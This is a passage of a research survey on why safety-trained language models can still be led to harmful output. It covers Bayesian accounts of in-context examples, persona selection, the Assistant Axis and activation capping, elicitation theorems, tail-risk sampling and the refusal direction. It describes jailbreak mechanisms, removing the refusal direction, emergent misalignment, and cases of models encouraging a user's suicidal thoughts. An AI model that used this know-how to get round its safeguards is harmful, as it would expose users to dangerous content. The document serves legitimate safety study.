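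p(next | n examples) = [ ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1) ] / [ ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn) ]

Here ρ₊ is the prior weight of the behaviour and ρ₋ is that of the alternative. P₊ is the probability of a typical example under the behaviour's source, and P₋ is its probability under the alternative. K is an efficiency factor that lets an example count for more or less than one update. After *n* examples, the ratio of the two sources' weights is (ρ₊/ρ₋) × (P₊/P₋)^(Kn), which is the posterior odds when every example has the same likelihood ratio. In the doubling example, P₊/P₋ = 2 and K = 1.

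Arora and colleagues first trained small models, of 8 to 114 million parameters, on artificial strings of symbols. Five random processes generated the strings in equal shares, so the researchers knew that the true prior was the same for each process. The priors they recovered by fitting the Bayesian law were noisy but roughly equal. Three rival formulas without a Bayesian basis fitted the whole curves about as well as the Bayesian law. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did best, with an error of 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for the closest rival.

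They then fine-tuned the models on strings from one of the five processes to try to suppress the other four, and used examples in the context to bring those four back. Light fine-tuning shifted the prior sharply towards the favoured process but left what the models had learned about the others (P₊) largely intact, so examples could bring them back. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved. Heavier fine-tuning also reduced P₊ for the suppressed processes. Direct preference optimisation lowered P₊ for every process, including the favoured one, and enough of it made all four formulas fit worse.

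The next test used seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, with contexts full of example answers to reasoning questions, personality questions or harmful requests. The Bayesian law's average error was 16.3%, compared with 16.0% to 16.8% for the alternatives, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Instruct version started with a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but given enough examples, its posterior still rose to the top of the scale.

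Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning only lowers the prior of harmful behaviour, but their evidence does not fully support this. They estimate the prior by fitting a curve, and formulas without a prior fit about as well. They compare only one pair of models, and in their artificial experiments heavier post-training also changed things other than the prior. They suggest that instruction tuning may be too small a share of training to do more, in which case the result could change as developers do more post-training. They also state that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian.

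### Later tests of the Bayesian account

Taking logarithms turns the product of odds into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used this form to predict the combined effect of putting examples in the context and steering a model's activations. They proposed that the examples add to the second term and that steering changes the first. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions that a character such as a psychopath or a nihilist would answer predictably. They put up to 128 of these questions, answered in character, into the context.

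With more examples, the probability of an in-character answer rose along an S-shaped curve, and steering shifted the curve left or right. A mathematical model of the curve, fitted at some steering strengths, predicted the results at others with a correlation of 0.98. This correlation is impressive, but the researchers had chosen behaviours they expected Llama to pick up almost perfectly within 128 examples. Llama was also answering yes or no in character, which is very different from writing harmful instructions.

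Their results show that in real models, unlike in the doubling example, later examples count for less than early ones. *N* examples have roughly the effect of N^(1−α) equally weighted ones, with α between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5 and the first example doubled the odds, 20 doublings would take 400 examples and 30 doublings would take 900. Offsetting the thousandfold cut in prior odds would then take 500 extra examples instead of ten. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that a lower prior may matter more in practice than the simple arithmetic implies, particularly when the context has limited room.

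In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied a stricter test: whether models satisfy the martingale property. Suppose the order of the data doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of one coin, and a Bayesian learner puts the chance of heads at 30%. If the learner simulates the next ten tosses from its own predictions and then predicts the eleventh, its answer will vary between simulations, but the average must still be 30% because simulated data contain no new information. Across three experiments, the researchers found that models violated this property. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

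The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different tests. Falck and colleagues tested whether the models' predictions are exactly consistent with each other, while Arora's and Bigelow's groups tested whether an S-shaped curve describes how behaviour changes with examples. A model can fail the first test and pass the second. The approximate account is enough to explain why context can overcome a low prior, but calculating how many examples a particular model will withstand requires first fitting the curve to that model.

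### The Persona Selection Model

A model that predicts dialogue well has to keep track of what each speaker is like. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to chat assistants. A persona is the character whose words the model is predicting, which for a chat model is normally the Assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to earlier writers and set out to name it and collect the evidence for it.

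Stated formally, the persona selection model treats training examples as evidence. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over characters, which includes many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful and some rude or manipulative. Each post-training example, a request paired with a reply, raises the probability of the versions that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. On this view, a context full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

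The account can explain emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a wish to harm people. A malicious programmer is much more likely than a conscientious one to insert a flaw unasked, so each example is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. When researchers reworded the requests to ask for insecure code, the effect on unrelated conversations disappeared. A conscientious assistant might also write insecure code on request, so those examples no longer favour a malicious one.

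The same reasoning could explain why signs of harm have opposite effects in the request and in the reply. A harmful request reveals a good deal about the user but very little about the Assistant, since a user could send it to a strict Assistant or a lax one. A compliant opening in the Assistant's own turn is much more informative. Suppose the odds of a lax Assistant are 1 to 99, a lax Assistant opens its answer compliantly half the time, and a strict one does so once in a thousand. After a compliant opening, the odds of a lax Assistant are

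(1/99) × (0.5/0.001) ≈ 5 to 1

A harmful continuation is then likely. Marks and colleagues make the same argument without numbers. They argue that once a reply begins compliantly, the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly. Another possible explanation is that post-training changed the model's predictions mainly for the first few words of a reply, which would produce the same pattern without any inference about characters.

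### The Assistant Axis

If a model represents how closely its current persona matches the Assistant, researchers should be able to detect this in its activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 replies per role to a fixed set of questions. Another model judged which replies were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those replies to get one point per role.

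They then looked for the direction along which the points varied most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The models' ordinary persona lay almost at the professional end. The researchers defined the axis more directly as

axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation over the other roles

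An activation's position along this axis is a single number that indicates how Assistant-like the model's current state is. Steering the models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to claim a human past or invent a new name for themselves. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose, so at least part of the axis seems to predate post-training.

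The researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns to find out which conversations move a model along the axis. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the Assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it, even without a jailbreak attempt. Models moved away when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for a particular authorial voice. Practical questions and requests for bounded tasks moved them toward the Assistant end.

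The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect) but barely predicted the change in position from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message. This conclusion fits poorly with the idea that evidence about the speaker builds up over a whole conversation, though each message also reflects what came before it.

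The researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second. Harmful answers tended to be more common when the first reply was farther from the Assistant end of the axis, a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). Replies at the Assistant end rarely led to harmful answers. At the other end, the rate depended on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant and gives little indication of which character it has moved towards.

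Lu and colleagues then tested a way of holding the model in place, which they call activation capping. At chosen layers it changes the activation *h* by the rule

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum position. If h·v is 3 and τ is 5, the rule adds 2*v* and brings the position up to 5. If h·v is already 5 or more, the rule does nothing. They set τ near the Assistant's usual position.

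Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama on prompts that assign the model a harmful character. It did not reduce overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one simulated conversation, the uncapped Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

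The reported reduction may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds on these same evaluations and reported the best. The same kind of prompt had also produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of replies harmful.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

If post-training selects from characters that the model already represents, those representations should exist early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for them at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026). A persona vector is a direction in the activations for a trait such as evil or sycophancy. To find one, the researchers had the model continue descriptions of characters with the trait and of characters without it. They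 kept the coherent outputs that showed the intended character and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's.

A usable vector for evil appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. It may have existed earlier, but the method can't find it until the model can write coherent text. Traits developed at different speeds, and humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished Instruct model, and the main findings held in a second model, Apertus-8B. This is good evidence that chat models inherit much of their ability to portray a malicious character from pretraining.

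Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how strongly the vectors steered OLMo after each stage of post-training. For evil and sycophancy, the effect fell only with direct preference optimisation. Latif and colleagues, however, found that most of the drop in OLMo 3's unsafe answers came during supervised fine-tuning. The results may differ because Latif and colleagues counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much steering along the evil direction changed answers to neutral questions. Supervised fine-tuning may have taught the model to refuse without making the evil character much harder to evoke. That would fit other evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in a model's activations.

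The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to 0, so the early vectors are partly aligned with the final ones. But if directions this far apart can all steer the same trait, successful steering doesn't show that researchers have found the direction the model uses.

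### Does a model really select a character?

A direction can also affect more than its label suggests. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how models track concepts through a story, reports that steering a model towards sadness also changed its estimate of anger. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line probably doesn't capture everything about the Assistant. The theory also doesn't require separate mechanisms for choosing a character and playing it. *R²A* (2026), a paper on training personas, divides a model's behaviour into these two steps but notes that the network need not implement them as separate modules.

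*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides some more direct evidence that models compare characters. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write short news summaries as 22 characters, then asked the model, in each character, whether it had written a given summary. For distinctive characters such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of the answer was how much less uncertain the model was when reading the text as that character than as the plain Assistant.

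That resembles a likelihood ratio with the Assistant as the alternative. G. also fed the model text in a character's voice under the ordinary Assistant prompt. The model assigned low probability to the text at first and higher probability as more of it accumulated, as one would expect if the weights were shifting. Both findings are correlations, and G. did not identify the internal computation behind them.

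Other results suggest that post-training can also teach a model to react differently to text that resembles its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), post-trained models made more concentrated predictions after text they had written themselves than after text by other models, even when all the models were playing the same pirate or scientist. The effect was specific to post-training. A harmful sentence that someone else puts into a model's reply might therefore affect the model differently from one it wrote itself.

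The results of *Story Imprinting* (2026) are hard to explain as selection from a fixed cast of characters. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, including 100 in which a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained without those 100 stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

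In further tests, the Assistant picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. *Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the Persona Selection Model, because the stories contain no AI and so should be evidence about the people in them rather than about the Assistant. The conflict may be mild, because the Assistant told the stories in training. Still, traits seem to spread between similar characters, so training can change the characters themselves as well as how much weight each one gets.

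Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. They think the claim that fine-tuning only reweights what the model had already learned is too strong. Some internal features appear only after post-training. These made up fewer than 1% of features in one comparison, and several relate to refusal. Claude models still behave much like base models outside the chat template. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the template, it continued the text as part of a code file.

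There are exceptions. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, stopped just before the result, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. It chose the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the corresponding base model typically chose the two outcomes about equally often. Marks and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, with no chat template, and it always changed the subject.

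In both tests, the text was not in the Assistant's voice, so a shift towards a better-behaved Assistant doesn't obviously explain the results. The Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. In terms of the mixture, post-training may have changed p(y | c, x), the way the harmful source continues. If so, more evidence for that source would not bring the instructions back. But Marks and colleagues report this degree of resistance only for certain types of extremely harmful content.

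## Choosing the context to make a harmful output likely

People who chat with a model can't change its weights, but they can change much of the text it conditions on. Choosing that text so that a fixed model produces a particular output is called elicitation. Training and elicitation work on the same quantity, the log-probability of a text:

training: choose θ to maximise Σ log p(x | θ), over the training texts *x*

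elicitation: choose *c* to maximise log p(y | c, θ), with θ fixed

θ stands for the model's weights, *c* for the context and *y* for the target output. Elicitation varies the context to make the target output more likely without changing the weights, whereas training adjusts the weights on a fixed set of texts. Rewording a question to get a better recipe is an informal kind of elicitation.

Changing the context can raise the probability of an output that was unlikely at first. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that adding four tokens or fewer could turn some of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one. It also reports that adding up to ten tokens could make any of the 75 most likely next tokens the most likely one at least 85% of the time. But these figures are for single tokens, and a harmful answer needs hundreds of tokens in a sensible order.

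### The choice of target

Fang and colleagues define the target of a jailbreak as any text in a set *H* of harmful continuations. The quantity that matters is then

P(harmful | c) = Σ p(y | c), over all *y* in *H*

Nobody can list every harmful text, so in practice a stand-in replaces *H*. One stand-in is an agreeable opening, in which the model accepts the request. The chain rule shows what this leaves out:

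p(opening and harmful content | c) = p(opening | c) × p(harmful content | c, opening)

Suppose one context gives the agreeable opening a probability of 0.9, but harmful content follows only 5% of the time, so the probability of both is 0.045. The other 95% of the agreeable replies might be generic advice, fiction or a late refusal. Another context gives the opening a probability of only 0.3, but harmful content follows half the time, so the probability of both is 0.15. The first context is three times as likely to produce the agreeable opening, but less than a third as likely to produce the opening followed by harmful content.

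The text a context is learned from also affects how strongly it pushes a model towards harmful output. Kim and colleagues found that this push was weak when the context was learned from already toxic text and the request contained no toxic words.

Another stand-in is the probability of one exact harmful text. This is usually tiny even when the model would readily help, because there are so many ways to write the same thing. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers three measures of whether Claude models would explain how to make dangerous substances: the probability of one fixed sentence, the probability of a key word within that sentence, and whether the key word appears anywhere in sampled replies. Scoring the fixed sentence takes little computation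 but misses every paraphrase. Sampling comes closest to measuring whether the model would give the explanation, but it takes far more computation and could still count a warning that names the key word as a harmful reply.

A text can be probable without being useful. Probability measures how expected a text is in its context, so a vague paragraph can easily be more probable than a correct set of quantities, and fluent but wrong instructions can be more probable than right ones. Shorter targets also tend to be more probable, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Evaluators therefore have to check separately whether a reply would actually help someone do harm.

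### Behavior Expectation Bounds

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves, within a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, that a context that elicits bad behaviour must always exist.

The framework gives each sentence *s* a score B(s) between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's expected score after a context *c* is

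B(c) = Σ B(s) × p(s | c), over all sentences *s*

The model's distribution over texts is a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the ill-behaved component's share before any context arrives, and it must be greater than zero. The theorem also needs two conditions:

- After any context, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
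- The two components remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the average of log( P₋(next sentence) / P₊(next sentence) ), taken over text from P₋, is greater than a positive constant β.

Under these conditions, for any ε > 0, some context brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

(1/β) × ( log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 )

The proof has three steps. The log ratios of *n* successive sentences add up, so for text drawn from P₋ the total averages more than βn. At least one such text must reach that average, and for this text *s*, P₊(s)/P₋(s) is at most e^(−βn). Putting *s* in the context then shifts the weights of the components, as in the posterior odds of the previous section. Wolf and colleagues show that the gap between the model's expected score and that of P₋ alone is at most

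2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s)

The last step is to choose *n* large enough that the ratio P₊(s)/P₋(s) falls below αε/4. The gap is then smaller than ε, and since P₋ scores at most γ, the model scores below γ + ε.

Solving the length formula for ε gives (4/α) × e^(−βn), so each extra sentence shrinks the gap between the guaranteed score and γ by a factor of e^β. The number of sentences needed depends on the prior weight α only through its logarithm. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives between about one and seven sentences, even though α is between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion.

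The theorem extends to three ordinary precautions, with some further assumptions for the first two. Adding a system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the sufficient context roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh them. Sampling *n* replies and keeping the best adds (log n)/β sentences to the sufficient context, which is less than one sentence for 100 replies and β = 5.

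Post-training could also offset its own benefit. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times higher in a chat version of Llama 2 than in its base model, and they conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowers α while making bad behaviour more distinguishable. Suppose training raises log 1/α from 6 to 30 and β from 4 to 20. The weight of the ill-behaved component falls from one in 400 to one in 10 trillion, but log 1/α divided by β stays at 1.5 sentences.

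### Does the theorem apply to real models?

The assumption that a mixture exists is mild, because any distribution can be split into two parts. The stated condition is that P₋ behaves badly after every context, but the proof needs this only for the one context *s*. The argument depends mostly on β. If P₊ also becomes more hostile after reading hostile text, each new sentence separates the components less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues found that later examples count for less, which suggests that this happens. Wolf and colleagues allow β to shrink gradually, but the required context length then no longer grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

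Their numbers are also rough, because they used separately fine-tuned models as substitutes for the true components, which nobody can extract from a trained network. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of statements probably differs from the original in style as well as behaviour, which would inflate β. About three sentences of context were enough to shift Llama 2 13B chat towards disagreeable statements, close to what the fitted curve implied. They tested two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a model can express either in one sentence. The theorem likewise covers only the next sentence unless the researchers redefine the unit of text, so it does not guarantee that a long set of instructions would be correct.

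The theorem needs a whole component that behaves badly and stays distinguishable, not just a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. The popular summary, that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be elicited, is true within the framework but omits this condition. A language model's last step usually gives every token some probability, so almost any text has a non-zero probability in theory, even one in which every word is wrong. Post-training that changed how the harmful component itself continues a text, as may have happened for some extreme content in Claude, could remove that component without making any single text impossible.

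Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, reached a related conclusion without assuming a mixture. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. They proved that many standard building blocks of modern networks are surjective for all or almost all weights, and that GPT-style transformers built from these blocks are too.

The basic case is a layer of the form

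g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

where LN rescales the vector *x* to a limited size and *f* is any continuous function. Because LN(x) stays within limits, so does f(LN(x)). To produce a chosen output *y*, we need an *x* equal to y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is a continuous function of *x* that never leaves some large ball, at least when LN includes the small constant that prevents division by zero in practice. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some *x* in the ball satisfies the equation. The proof doesn't depend on what training taught *f*, so no amount of safety training changes the result.

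The result for transformers applies to inputs that are vectors of continuous numbers. A chat user types tokens, which correspond to a finite set of vectors, so the vector that produces *y* may not match any sequence of tokens. The result is therefore further from an ordinary conversation than Wolf and colleagues' theorem, though it is more general.

Neither result establishes how hard it is to find the context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ contexts of 20 tokens, so nobody could try them all. In Wolf and colleagues' proof, the context comes from the component P₋, which isn't available for a real model, and their experiments show only that a substitute can work for simple attitudes. Jiang and Haghtalab state that the right input may be infeasible to compute. A developer can't promise that no harmful context exists, but might make such contexts so hard to find that few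 people succeed. Both results also apply only to what the model itself generates, so they don't cover a separate program that checks its output.

### The risk from repeated sampling

Repeated sampling can sometimes produce a harmful reply without any search for a context that makes one likely. If a harmful reply has a probability of 0.001, the earlier formula for repeated samples, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, gives a chance of about 63% that it appears at least once in 1,000 independent samples from the same context. The expected number of harmful replies is one, but about 37% of such batches contain none and 26% contain two or more. The chance of at least one is 9.5% with 100 samples and 95% with 3,000. Conversely, an evaluator who sees no harmful reply in 1,000 samples can rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 0.003.

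Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect on five chat models. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark without any jailbreak. They first took one greedy reply to each request, then sampled 10,000 replies to each at temperature 1. A judge model scored the harmfulness of every reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

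| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing more samples per request also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples, it gave harmful replies to more.

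Errors by the judge are a serious concern with so many samples. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would make 63% of requests look unsafe after 10,000 tries, even if every reply was harmless. The Olmo result puts some limit on the false-alarm rate. If false alarms were spread evenly over requests, a rate above about two in 100,000 would have made more than the observed 17.9% of requests look unsafe. The judge may still err more often on other models, whose replies could include more borderline text. The percentages in the right-hand column are therefore less certain than the finding that "safe" models sometimes give harmful answers to plain requests.

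### Estimating the probability of rare harmful replies

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute and still gives only an imprecise estimate of the probability of a harmful one. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true probability of about 0.0005 to 0.0018, and one harmful reply is compatible with roughly 0.000003 to 0.0006.

Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling. They sample from a less safe version of the model, *q*, which produces harmful replies more often, and then correct for the difference. For *k* replies *x₁* to *xₖ*, the estimate is

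(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the original model. Suppose *q* gives harmful replies half the time, and each of those replies is 500 times as likely under *q* as under *p*. Then 1,000 samples from *q* contain about 500 harmful replies, each weighted by 1/500. The weights add up to about 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 0.001. With 1,000 ordinary samples from *p*, the same estimate would rest on about one harmful reply.

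They made *q* by steering the model's activations and partly blending the steered model's predictions with the original model's. If *q* strays too far from *p*, a few replies get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable, so they used a tenth of the requests to choose how far *q* should be from *p*. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

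Angell and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling only on requests that produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000, so its estimates for the rarest cases are unchecked. One of these estimates, for Phi-4, is five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of direct samples. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single-turn requests to models without a separate reasoning stage.

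Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours overestimates, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. A precise estimate for one wording of a request therefore gives little information about what happens when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

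### From one request to many

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, set out to predict the risk over many different requests. If request *i* produces the harmful output with probability *pᵢ*, and the model answers each request once, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 requests has a 0.00001 probability of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. If one request has a probability of 0.5 and the rest have a probability of zero, the chance is 50%. The totals are similar, but only in the second case can the risk be removed by blocking a single request.

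Jones and colleagues fit a trend to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extrapolate it to larger numbers of requests. For many behaviours, the negative logarithm of the highest probability expected among *n* requests shrinks by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In an invented example, the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so the negative base-10 logarithm shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives a probability of about 0.002 for 10,000 requests, and doing so once more gives about 0.017 for 100,000.

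They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores rather than to the highest, was too low 72% of the time. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

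Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled replies and searched them for key words. In that test, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. All the forecasts assume that future requests resemble the test requests. People who change their wording after each refusal break that assumption, and the study included no such users.

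Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates, training on 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicting the worst risk in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but a random split would put rewordings of the same requests in both groups, which makes the test easier than predicting the response to entirely new requests.

For still rarer events, the choice of estimation method may depend on whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied inputs that make a small transformer rank a particular token first, which occur with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for such inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero, which could make a model seem safer than it is. An older method that recombines parts of the model's activations avoids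 zeros but tends to overestimate the probability.

Parulekar and Liu's method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be reached in eight steps, each with a probability of 0.1 given the one before. The method was less biased than the older one in models with one and four layers, and about equally biased in a model with two. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method could do better because its errors tended to be overestimates. These events are single tokens in tiny models, much simpler than harmful replies by a chatbot, but the same choice between methods would arise there. A developer checking for weapon instructions might reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high, but for one deciding which requests to send to human reviewers, overestimates would cause false alarms.

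## How a harmful request is recognised and refused

A model's probability of refusing comes from computations it carries out between reading the request and choosing the first token of its reply. In the small chat models that researchers have studied most, this process seems to have four stages: the model reads the words, represents the request as harmful, forms a tendency to refuse, and chooses a first token such as "Sorry". The third stage sometimes fails after the second succeeds, and the model then answers a request that it represents as harmful.

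### From the request to the first reply token

A transformer revises the activation of each token, the list of numbers that represents it, in a series of layers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write one revision as

activation after layer *l* = activation after layer *l* − 1 + attention + MLP

The attention term brings in information from this token and the ones before it. The MLP term (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) transforms the activation further. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

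Attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so only activations at the request's last token and later tokens can reflect the whole request. In a chat, the chat template places tokens between the request and the reply, and the model generates the first token of its reply from the activation at the last template token.

### Directions and steering

To find a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, researchers usually subtract one average activation from another, as Lu and colleagues did for the Assistant Axis. They take both averages at one layer and one token position:

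v = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the original activation and α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 1, a harmless request at (1, 4) moves to (3, 4), so its first number now resembles that of a harmful request and its second is unchanged. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. If steering changes the reply, the direction affects the model's behaviour and isn't just a pattern that researchers can detect.

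In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used this method on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction controlled refusal. They took the direction from the template tokens after the request, as *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

The result showed that refusal is easy to control from inside a model, but not what the direction represents. The models refused most of the harmful requests and answered most of the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao and colleagues note that later work often assumed the direction represented harm.

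### The role of the template tokens

Zhao and colleagues first deleted the template tokens after the request, so that the model had to reply straight after the user's last word. They tested three chat models on harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard dataset.

| Model | Refusal rate with the template tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
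| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The researchers suggest that the model may not form its refusal signal until it has processed the template tokens. That fits the large drop in refusals in Llama 3. But all three models still refused most requests without the tokens, so some of the tendency to refuse must form earlier or in some other way. Deleting the tokens also removes the sign that it is the assistant's turn, and a chat model may then continue the text much as a base model would. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would miss any refusal worded unusually.

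### The clustering test

If harm and refusal are separate, they should come apart in the cases where the model makes a mistake. There are two kinds of mistake: answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). Zhao and colleagues compared these cases with two reference groups, the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. For an activation *h* they calculated

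s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, centre of answered harmless requests)

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the two cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, *s* is 0.2 and the request is grouped with the refused harmful requests.

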